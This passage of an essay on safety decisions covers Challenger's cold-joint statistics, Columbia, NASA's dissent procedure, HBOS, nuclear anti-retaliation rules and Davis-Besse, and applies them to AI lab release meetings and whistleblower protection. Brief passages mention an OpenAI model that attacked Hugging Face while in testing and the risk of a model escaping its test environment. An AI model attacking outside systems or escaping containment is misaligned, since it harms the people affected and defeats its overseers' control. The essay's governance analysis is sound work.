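Mulloy's complaint about a new rule on the eve of a launch has some merit, because nobody can run a programme if any worried engineer can invent a limit overnight. But NASA already had a temperature requirement, and the managers disagreed about what it covered. Reinartz believed the motor was qualified from 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy said the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F, and that other parts could be colder. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel would stay warm for hours even at 100 below zero. A limit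 that clearly applied to every part would have stopped the launch without any debate about how cold affected the rubber.

### What the engineers could have shown

Thiokol's charts contained past damage and past temperatures, but none of them plotted one against the other for every flight. The discussion therefore narrowed to the soot at 53°F and at 75°F. The full record fits in a small table:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with field joint damage | Flights without |
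|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The evidence linking cold to damage is in the last column, which shows that all seventeen undamaged flights were warm. The damaged flights alone, four cold and three warm, show no such link.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did the full calculation in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), part of which the University of Waterloo uses to teach students the danger of judging a trend from incomplete data. They used only the 23 earlier flights with records of the rings' condition, and nothing from the accident itself. Their method was logistic regression, which fits an equation of the form

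log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

where p is the chance of damage, T is the temperature, and the data determine a and b. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. If b is negative, each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by the same factor, so p climbs towards 1 but never passes it. Dalal and his colleagues ran the analysis on the number of damaged rings and again on whether a flight had any damage, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect.

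A damaged ring may not leak badly, and most of the damaged rings on earlier flights had still sealed. The statisticians therefore also estimated how likely damage was to lead to disaster. They put the chance of a catastrophic field joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, the temperature at launch. They estimated that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut the chance to about 2 percent.

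The shuttle had six field joints. If they failed independently of one another, a 13 percent chance of failure for the whole launch means about 2.3 percent for each joint. Such a joint works more than 97 times in 100, which helps explain why it could pass many tests and still be far too dangerous for a crew.

These estimates are rough because the launch was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight, and a curve fitted to warmer flights may not hold at that temperature. But even at 60°F, the estimated chance of losing the crew was one in fifty, which is terrible. The engineers' limit of 53°F would therefore have avoided the worst of the danger without making the shuttle safe.

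Nobody at Thiokol could probably have produced a probabilistic risk assessment in an afternoon, but they could have made the small table above by hand if they had the joint temperature for each flight. They could also have pointed out that the forecast for launch time, 29°F, was 3.6 standard deviations below the average launch temperature of 68.4°F.

This might not have persuaded Marshall. Thiokol's charts included four motors fired on the ground at 47°F to 52°F without any soot getting past the rings. If those tests count as undamaged cold flights, damage occurred in four of eight cold cases and three of twenty warm ones. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 13, compared with one in 300 when only the flights are counted. The engineers had a good reason to leave the tests out, since technicians had packed extra putty into those motors in a way that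 was impossible on the shuttle. But a manager who wanted proof of danger could still have called the matter unproven.

The engineers should not have had to prove that the launch was unsafe, though better statistics would have helped them do so. If Thiokol had instead needed to show that the joint was safe at 29°F, the lack of any flight below 53°F would have been enough to stop the launch.

### Gamblers or believers

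Many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule, and there is evidence for this. Thiokol's contract was up for renewal, and in December 1985 NASA had announced rules for bringing in a second supplier, which threatened the company's monopoly. NASA was also considering a $75 million bonus for Thiokol, close to the maximum. The commission concluded that the company's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Marshall had apparently also told Thiokol to delete a sentence about low temperatures from the conclusions of its August 1985 briefing to headquarters.

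But a coldly calculating manager should have greatly feared an explosion, because it would cost Thiokol far more than a day's delay and the contract carried a large penalty for losing a mission. Hardy said openly that he would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, which would be odd if he were determined to launch. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him.

Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that she had also suspected misconduct until she read the documents behind the commission's report. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake and that the managers had followed NASA's rules, as she summarises in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998).

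Her explanation has three parts. The first is the normalisation of deviance in the booster group, which found a local cause for each case of damage and declared the risk acceptable. The second is that NASA expected its staff to be rigorous, keep to cost and schedule, and follow procedure, all at once. Following procedure faithfully reassured them about the engineering. The third, which she calls structural secrecy, helps to explain why nobody outside the group noticed and stepped in.

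This account explains Boisjoly's failure to stop the launch better than the gamble theory does, because numbers counted for more than intuition in NASA's engineering culture and he had brought photographs. It also fits what Mulloy later told a Senate committee, that NASA "got into a group-think about this problem".

Several parts of Vaughan's account are open to doubt, though. She writes that most launches had no booster anomalies and that the damage seemed random. That fits the first nine flights, but the commission's records show damage to a field or nozzle joint on twelve of the fifteen flights before Challenger. Her claim that managers broke no rules conflicts with Aldrich's testimony. He said the programme's requirements clearly obliged Marshall to bring critical problems to him, and that Marshall and headquarters had discussed the joints in 1985 outside the documented reporting channels.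 Mulloy said in his defence that he did not consider the problem critical, and whether he broke a rule or misjudged a fact is partly a matter of definition.

Normalisation also explains the years of drift better than it explains the final night. It explains why managers were used to burnt rings, but on 27 January the engineers who knew the joint best said that this launch was not normal, and their bosses overruled them. Vaughan does give pressure a role, arguing that it shaped what people thought reasonable before they consciously weighed anything. That may be true, but it is very hard to test.

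*The Challenger Accident*, NASA's own history, sides with Marshall on several points. It criticizes the commission for dismissing what Marshall's staff said and for interpreting events in hindsight. Marshall's managers sincerely believed the joint was safe and regarded their questions on the call as ordinary scrutiny. They didn't know that Thiokol's top managers were in the room in Utah, or that those managers had overruled the engineers. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, the dissenters at Thiokol said nothing.

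The complaint about Thiokol is fair, but Marshall had its own silent dissenters. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, told his boss that he supported the contractor "100 percent" and that it was too cold to launch. His boss did not tell Hardy, and Powers would not go over his boss's head. Hardy had asked his advisers not to let him make a dumb mistake, but he never learned of Powers's objection.

Vaughan's account probably explains the years before 1986 better, and Thiokol's dependence on its customer probably explains more of the half-hour discussion in Utah. A lab can design its own meetings without settling the question, but it needs rules that would work on both kinds of managers, because those who sincerely believe a model is safe won't notice that they have lowered their standards, and those under commercial pressure may not want to notice.

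### A go-or-stop meeting for an AI lab

Suppose a lab wants to give 3,000 employees an AI agent that works unattended for three days. The agent behaved well in tests, which covered runs of up to eight hours. A safety engineer suspects that longer runs will bring out behaviour the tests missed, but she has no data because nobody has tried longer runs.

If she must show that the agent is dangerous, she will lose the argument, as Boisjoly did. A default of no instead requires the agent's developers to show that it is safe enough, so they must deal with the missing data. They can restrict the agent to eight hours, or test it for three days and come back. The default also answers Mulloy's complaint, because everyone knows beforehand that anything outside the tested range needs new evidence.

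Developers can't prove that an agent is perfectly safe, any more than Thiokol could for a booster, so the lab should ask them to meet a standard that it set in advance. If the standard is impossible to meet, managers will start to waive it, as NASA was doing in 1985.

OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't allow the release of models it rates "High" until they have adequate safeguards. Much therefore depends on the rating, which is a matter of judgment. When reviewers can't agree on whether a model has reached the threshold, the lab should assume that it has. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms already works this way, because staff must show that an alarm is false.

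The developers should choose their tests before they see any results, and send the results round at least two working days before the meeting. Evidence that arrives later could still stop them from going ahead, but to reverse a decision to stop, they would have to call another meeting, with a new written argument that the original objectors have had time to read. Kilminster's argument for launching Challenger was about half an hour old when he read it from a notepad, so this rule would have kept the shuttle on the pad that morning, whatever the managers' motives were.

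The written argument is often called a safety case. It states what the lab wants to do and under what conditions, why the remaining risk is acceptable, what evidence supports each step, and which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Kilminster's recommendation relied partly on the second ring as a backup, and a reviewer with a day to check could have found that NASA no longer counted it as one. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports already cover much of what a safety case contains. A lab could add a list of changes that would end its approval, such as a longer run time or access to new tools.

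One named person should make the decision at the meeting. Nobody on the Challenger call had the authority to launch the shuttle, yet the call effectively decided the launch. Hardy relied on Thiokol, Lucas relied on Thiokol's fax, and Aldrich and Moore relied on hearing of no objections. At a lab, the person deciding should hear objectors directly, not through their managers, then write down the most serious objection and the reason for going ahead despite it.

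At OpenAI, one person decides whether to go ahead. Anthropic's 2025 policy required two people to agree, so one optimist could not approve a model alone. Google DeepMind relies on councils, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell who would be accountable for a bad decision.

Safety staff should vote in writing before anyone senior gives an opinion. Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, admitted that people there might go quiet "when the boss had spoken". Asking afterwards whether anyone disagrees, as Reinartz did, is too late. Each reviewer would vote go or no, and "I can't assure you that it's safe" would count as a no. The votes would reach the decider and the board with names and reasons, and no manager could summarise them on the way.

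If one no from the safety staff blocks a model for good, a single very cautious reviewer can stop the company. But a no that the decider can note and ignore is no stronger than McDonald's advice about the ships. A reasonable compromise is for any no from the safety staff to hold the decision until a board committee has heard the reviewer and the developers, with perhaps 72 hours to answer. The deadline would respect OpenAI's rule that its advisers can't "filibuster", and the hold would make sure that the board's committee learned of a dispute, which OpenAI's framework does not. Aldrich did not learn of the dispute when Mulloy phoned him about the parachutes.

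The lab should hold this meeting whenever it gives more people access to a model, including its own staff. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so a meeting held only before public release would have come too late.

Keeping a model for internal use only reduces the danger from customers, but does little about the danger of the model escaping from its own test environment. The most important decision is therefore whether to restrict the model to a small monitored group or switch it off, and the meeting's agenda should include these options as well as whether to release it.

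Some of a lab's staff may doubt that a model is safe without being able to show that it is dangerous. If the default were not to go ahead, they would not have to prove that the model will escape. The directors would also know from recorded votes whether three or thirty of the forty people who had examined the model doubted that it was safe.

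## Recording objections and protecting the people who make them

A recorded vote helps only if people are willing to cast it. Many will keep quiet if they expect to be ignored or fired. NASA had the first problem in January 2003, when engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle Columbia's wing and did not get them.

### Columbia's missing pictures

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. No camera had a clear view of the impact. The Defense Department had equipment that might have photographed the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such pictures. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team analysing the damage, sent one of them to a manager in the engineering department and asked whether NASA could "beg" for outside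 help.

On 22 January two shuttle managers contacted the Defense Department about pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this and looked for someone with a formal requirement for them. She found nobody and cancelled the request without asking Rocha's team. Rocha had gone through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers assumed that the engineers wanted the pictures but didn't need them. His team also faced a reversed burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986. It had to show that the damage was serious before it could get the pictures, which were the evidence it needed.

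Rocha then drafted an email that called the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. In it, he recalled the NASA posters with the words "If it's not safe, say so". He showed the draft to colleagues but never sent it. Columbia broke up on 1 February. A study for the accident board concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage early in the flight, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible.

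### NASA's procedure for dissent

The posters encouraged Rocha to speak up, but they gave him no right to an answer. After the accident NASA wrote a formal route for dissent into its rules for managing space projects. Under these rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or dissent formally. A formal dissent needs a sound technical or managerial reason and must be important enough for higher management to review. It has four steps:

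1. When time permits, the two sides write a joint memo with the facts they agree on, each side's reasoning and what each side recommends.
2. They send the memo to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
3. The manager who decides the matter puts the decision in writing, gives it to the dissenter and adds it to the project's records.
4. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal one level at a time, as far as the head of NASA.

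The notice to the second level is probably the most valuable part. It is designed to prevent what happened before the Challenger launch, when two managers at Marshall treated the argument about the seals as settled and didn't tell their superiors about it. The joint memo is also useful, because it would have required Ham to find out who wanted the pictures and why.

The weakness is that somebody has to start the process. Rocha could not bring himself to email managers he knew, and sending a formal memo that also alerts their bosses takes even more courage. NASA's technical authorities, the specialists who are paid and managed from outside the project, make it easier to start the process because objecting is part of their job.

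### STS-121 and Starliner

In June 2006, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, recommended against launching the shuttle flight STS-121. NASA had already removed one large piece of foam from the fuel tank, but engineers worried about the ice/frost ramps, smaller foam wedges that covered brackets on the tank. NASA itself had rated foam from these ramps as likely to cause a catastrophe at some point in the shuttle's remaining life. O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before launching.

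Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to fly. He argued that foam damage threatened the shuttle more than the crew, who could stay on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. He also worried that a delay would squeeze later flights into less time before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese wrote their reasons on the flight readiness certificate and did not appeal. They said publicly that they did not think the foam threatened the crew's safe return, and that NASA was accepting the risk with its "eyes wide open".

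The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely. This doesn't prove Griffin right, since a danger that is likely to cause one disaster over many flights usually won't cause one on any given flight. But the procedure worked, because the person with the authority to stop the launch heard the objection directly from the objectors, gave a reason that others could examine, and accepted responsibility by name.

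Starliner is a harder case because the cautious side won. In June 2024 the Boeing capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station for a planned stay of about a week. Five of its 28 small steering thrusters failed on the approach, and helium was leaking from the system that drives them. Engineers spent the summer arguing about whether the capsule could bring the crew home. Boeing was confident it could, but on 24 August NASA chose to send it back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

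NASA had handled dissent much less well than it seemed from outside, according to the investigation it published in February 2026. Staff described shouting in meetings, and some told investigators that colleagues dismissed views that did not support their preferred outcome. Jared Isaacman, by then the administrator, said that disagreements over the crew's return had turned into unprofessional conduct while the astronauts were still in orbit. He also thought that wanting to keep Boeing's capsule in service had distorted NASA's decisions. NASA now classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which it had not done in 2024.

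NASA had its dissent procedure throughout that summer, but a procedure that starts with a formal memo does little for someone who has already stopped speaking up in meetings. A good final decision is poor evidence that an organisation handles disagreement well, because the people who kept quiet may have had something important to add.

### What an overruled objection is good for

O'Connor and Scolese's written objection did not delay STS-121, but it forced Griffin to explain why the crew would survive foam damage, and that explanation committed NASA to having a rescue shuttle available. If they had not put the objection in writing, he could have approved the flight without making that argument.

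An objection is more useful if it includes a prediction. Suppose a ferry company's safety officer thinks the bow door's seal is worn, and the operations director sails anyway. If the officer writes only that she disagrees, nobody will reread the note unless the boat sinks. If she writes that she expects more than ten litres of water behind the door after a rough crossing, the crew can measure it when they return. If they find more than that, the company would reconsider the decision before the next sailing. After fifty such notes, the board could also count how often she was right, which nobody can work out from inquiries into disasters.

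Written objections have drawbacks. An objector may feel that she has done her duty by writing a memo, and a manager may cite the memo as proof of having listened. Company lawyers often dislike such records because opponents can use them in court after an accident. This gives managers a reason not to keep the records, so there is a case for the board to require them.

### Paul Moore and HBOS

The record matters even more to an objector who later loses their job. Paul Moore, a former KPMG partner, was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the British bank whose risk staff lacked the power to stop its lending. In 2004 he reviewed how the bank sold its products. By his own account, he warned the board in July that the bank was "going too fast" and was endangering its customers and the wider financial system. He also claims that the finance director kept the warning out of the minutes.

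HBOS removed Moore in November 2004. He told the Sunday Herald that James Crosby, the chief executive, had fired him and sent him a memo containing the words "The decision is mine and mine alone". Crosby told a parliamentary commission in 2012 that Moore's job had become redundant in a routine restructuring, and he denied that HBOS had removed him for being a source of challenge.

Moore answered that his job could not have been redundant because the regulator required banks to have somebody in it. But a bank can abolish one person's post and give the required duties to somebody else. Moore also said that his replacement was a sales manager who had never worked in risk. If so, this is stronger evidence against Crosby than the regulator's requirement, because a bank that only wanted to reorganise would have had little reason to give up the expertise.

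Moore brought a claim for unfair dismissal as a whistleblower, and HBOS settled it for a substantial sum on the condition that he keep quiet. HBOS also commissioned KPMG to investigate, and in 2005 the firm found no evidence that the bank had dismissed him for raising concerns. The Financial Services Authority, Britain's regulator, accepted that finding. Crosby later called the report "completely independent". Moore objected that KPMG was the bank's own auditor and had failed to interview key witnesses.

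KPMG was the wrong firm to assess Moore's claims, though its conclusion may have been correct. It was HBOS's auditor and earned fees from the bank, and if Moore was right about the weak controls, people would have asked why KPMG had missed them. The regulator was not an ideal judge either, because Crosby sat on its board at the time.

In February 2009, after the bank collapsed, Moore ended his silence by giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. Crosby, by then the regulator's deputy chairman, resigned the next day.

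Moore was right that HBOS was growing too fast before its collapse. But his review concerned sales, while the largest losses came from corporate loans on commercial property. Accepting his advice would probably not have been enough to prevent those losses. His dismissal may have done more harm through its effect on his colleagues, who had seen him lose his job after giving the board bad news. Nobody can measure that effect, but proper minutes would at least have settled what he had said.

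### Boisjoly and McDonald

Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald had far better evidence that they were right. After they told the Presidential Commission in February 1986 how Thiokol had overruled its engineers, Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility and kept Boisjoly away from NASA during the redesign of the joint. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, protested publicly, and members of Congress threatened the company's contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of the redesign. He stayed until he retired in 2001, and the new joint never caused an accident.

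Boisjoly went on sick leave with post-traumatic stress within months and never returned. Colleagues and neighbours shunned him because they feared for their jobs. He sued Thiokol and lost, then spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics.

Both men had national attention, and a disaster had confirmed their warning, but Thiokol changed course only when Congress, which funded its largest customer, stepped in. Someone who objects to a launch that then goes well has neither advantage, so protection needs to be in place before anybody knows who was right.

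### The nuclear rule against retaliation

A US federal rule, 10 CFR 50.7, prohibits nuclear operators and their contractors from punishing an employee for raising a safety concern with the employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), testifying, or refusing to break safety rules. Punishment includes changes to pay and duties as well as dismissal. The rule protects employees even if their concerns turn out to be wrong, but the operator may still dismiss them for unrelated reasons.

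An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. She must show that her safety concern contributed to how she was treated. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Under such a rule, HBOS would have had to prove that the restructuring was genuine. The department can order the employer to reinstate her and repay lost wages, and the NRC can separately fine the operator or act against its licence. The rule also bans any agreement, including a settlement, that would stop an employee from taking concerns to the NRC.

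The evidence that this works is mixed. The rule had been in force for over a decade when George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained that the operator was moving spent fuel in a way its licence did not allow. He said he was harassed for it. In 1996, an NRC review found that Millstone had tolerated little dissent for years, so the rule had not prevented retaliation there.

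The NRC then made the operator hire an outside firm to oversee how it treated employees' concerns, and kept the reactors shut until the NRC was satisfied. Two restarted after more than two years, and the third never did. Staff survey results improved during the shutdown. The threat of keeping the plant idle seems to have helped much more than employees' right to complain.

The rule applies to every plant, so nobody can compare plants with and without it. Employees win few complaints outright, which could mean that retaliation is rare or that it is hard to prove.

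### What AI lab staff may say, and to whom

The nuclear rule would probably have banned the exit terms OpenAI used until May 2024, which asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Anthropic, which had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, said that summer that it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

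California's SB 53 has given some lab employees legal protection since January 2026. It is narrower than the nuclear rule.

| | Nuclear rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees of operators and their contractors | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Suspected safety violations | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 |
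| To whom | Employer, regulator, other official proceedings | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| What the employer must prove | That it would have acted the same way anyway | The same |
| Remedies | Job and lost pay back; the NRC can fine the operator or act against its licence | The employee can sue for an injunction and legal costs |

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company has to update the employee who made the report every month and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI's directors therefore have a source of warnings that executives do not write. But a lab can release a model within days, so quarterly reports cannot replace the right to hold a decision until the board's committee has heard the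 objection.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024 and has an anonymous hotline. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer. The exception is sensible because the officer jointly approves the decisions that staff are most likely to complain about.

### Two resignations

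None of these channels was designed for a complaint that the whole company is going too fast. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he was outside the safety function and SB 53 probably did not cover him. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake.

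Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what racing would lead to. His resignation is therefore evidence of where an insider thinks the company is heading, not of a particular decision it got wrong.

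Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, reports that Anthropic then told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei wanted to pace development, while Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

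People who still worked at Anthropic went further. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly called Coxon correct and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. It is hard to imagine a risk officer at HBOS writing this about the bank and keeping the job. Anthropic's tolerance of such statements is a good sign, though agreeing with a general warning is easier for a company than accepting an objection to an imminent release.

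David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's method of releasing models, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him. He wrote that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear plants and use layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

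OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Most of these measures concern better safeguards, whereas Robinson's complaint was that the sprint between launches left too little time for care. That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This was the stronger reply, because a company whose culture was broken in every respect would probably have launched the model.

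### Leaving, or staying to object

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks that safety-minded staff should leave the AI labs. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to researchers at the labs, he argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned about motivated reasoning, writing that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Bengio has an interest in persuading staff to leave, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire them, but he acknowledged a reason to stay, which is that staff at the labs have far more information and resources than anyone outside.

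Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that many of his former colleagues feel trapped between stepping aside for less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Benton chose a third option and joined METR, which evaluates the labs from outside.

Departures also change what the remaining reviewers can tell the board. Suppose forty reviewers examine a model and twenty vote no. If ten of those twenty had resigned the month before, the directors would see ten objections from thirty reviewers, a third instead of half, even though the model would be just as dangerous. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The members who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so it loses its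 most vocal critics. He also noted that a credible threat to leave makes managers listen.

Whether to stay or resign probably depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who thinks the models are too dangerous makes them more capable by coming to work, and has no formal say over their release. Given his views, leaving made sense for Coxon. A safety reviewer who leaves removes a check, so she should need a stronger reason to go. She has good reason to stay while her objections reach someone who can act on them, but much less if the same executives keep rejecting them and nobody else hears them. She can also object jointly with other employees, since a large group is far harder to punish than one person. In July, more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

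If a reviewer resigns, the board should learn why before the press does. A lab could easily arrange for the reviewer to spend an hour with the board's safety committee, without managers present.

### Making safety officers hard to remove

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed protecting safety staff the way American law has protected some public officials. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause, which traditionally means something like misconduct or neglect of duty. They can therefore raise interest rates before an election without losing their jobs. The Federal Reserve also funds itself, so politicians can't punish it by cutting its budget.

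Caputo would apply this to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and to the staff who test its models. The board would have to ratify their appointments, they would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work regardless of how fast the company grew. He argues that OpenAI's directors depend on the group for information to counterbalance the chief executive, who controls the group's membership.

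European Union law bars a large bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the directors who oversee management. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in 2015 that a bank also announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Under such rules, Lehman could still have replaced Madelyn Antoncic, but its executives would have had to explain to the directors why the officer who opposed the loans was leaving.

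A protected officer can be stubborn or incompetent, and Caputo accepts that resistance from safety staff would slow decisions and use resources that could go into beneficial products. American courts have turned against this kind of protection for government officials, largely because it weakens the president's control. That objection matters less for a company, whose board can choose to limit its chief executive's control. A lab could reduce these problems by protecting only a few senior reviewers, giving them fixed terms of perhaps four years, and letting the board's safety committee remove them for reasons given in writing.

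The protection would also have to cover changes to the reviewer's job. Crosby maintained that he had not removed Moore and that the job had disappeared in a restructuring. AI labs restructure often. If a lab abolishes a protected reviewer's job, moves her to other work or cuts her staff by half, the committee should treat the change as a removal and ask for reasons as it would for any other removal.

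Even then, the protection depends on how much power the board has. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. He was reinstated within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

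## Checking the function from outside

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, but they had to reinstate him. Safety staff who rely on the board alone for protection may therefore also need the backing of someone the company can't remove. At a ferry company, this would be a port inspector who can stop a boat from sailing even when the operations director, the chief executive and the board all want it to go.

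Some people go further and argue that internal safety functions are strong only where outside force makes them so. Much in the nuclear record supports this. Millstone's treatment of dissent improved only while the regulator was keeping its reactors shut. But the most awkward case for the argument is also a nuclear plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. It had the independent quality assurance that Criterion I requires, a company review board, visits from an industry body and a federal inspector on site, and acid still ate a hole in its reactor.

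### The hole in the reactor lid

The water that cools a reactor like Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of this water leaked through cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's six-inch-thick steel lid. In March 2002, workers repairing one of the tubes found a cavity beside it. The operator's first investigation, FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), put the cavity at about 6.6 inches long and up to five inches wide. Only a stainless steel lining about 0.3 inches thick still held back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

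GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the fullest account of the regulator's part. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had given way, the cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years and left plenty of signs. Rust and boric acid piled up on the lid, and the acid also clogged the filters of the air monitors around the reactor. By late 2001 staff were changing those filters every day or two instead of every month.

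The plant's own quality assurance staff missed it. During the refuelling shutdown in spring 2000, workers stopped cleaning the lid while some of the acid was still on it. An internal quality audit then praised the engineers for cleaning it thoroughly. FENOC had also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, so staff had to look through five-by-seven-inch openings. A second company investigation, in August 2002, blamed managers for putting production first and doing only the minimum that the regulations required. Independence protects checkers who have found a problem, but it does little to help them find one if they accept somebody else's word that the work is done.

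The regulator, the NRC, keeps inspectors at every American nuclear plant. During the 2000 shutdown, plant staff showed the inspector at Davis-Besse a picture of the rust and acid on the reactor lid. He did not know what it could mean and did not fully pass it on. GAO thought some of his colleagues might have recognised the problem. The NRC also rated the operator a good performer throughout these years, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. A mistaken good rating is hard to correct, because the regulator then collects less of the evidence that would show it was wrong.

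Reviews by the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), did not lead anyone to look under the deposits either. The utilities set up INPO after Three Mile Island, and it sends teams to evaluate each plant about every two years. It keeps its plant reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its teams overlooked the rust or mentioned it without effect. When FENOC investigated the damage, it asked one person from its own nuclear review board and one from INPO to assess management's decisions. Both may have been frank, but their own organisations had also failed to catch the problem.

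### A deadline halfway between two dates

In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its tubes, which could make a tube snap off. That August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. A proper inspection required a shutdown. Most operators of the reactors at greatest risk agreed to the date, but FirstEnergy, FENOC's parent, wanted Davis-Besse to run until it was due to refuel on 31 March 2002.

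The NRC drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse. It had issued only one such order to an operating plant in its 28 years. Instead of issuing a second, it bargained with the company, and they agreed on the middle of February. The plant shut down on the 16th, 47 days after the NRC's preferred date and 43 days before the company's. Nothing about the cracks made this compromise date safe.

GAO could not work out how the NRC had justified the delay. The agency had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so staff borrowed the guidance for licence amendments. They first concluded that the plant failed several of the safety factors in that guidance, and nobody recorded how they later concluded that it passed. GAO's consultants said the staff's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted. The agency gave no written rationale for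 more than a year. In December 2002 its own inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare the company money, which meant the outside body had made the same trade between cost and safety as the managers it was supposed to check.

The NRC complained that GAO had overlooked how much a regulator must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. The complaint was fair, since FENOC employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past the deadline. FENOC accepted this in 2006, when it agreed to pay $28 million, and juries later convicted two of the employees. But a regulator that depends on the operator's account has much the same weakness as the audit that praised the cleaning.

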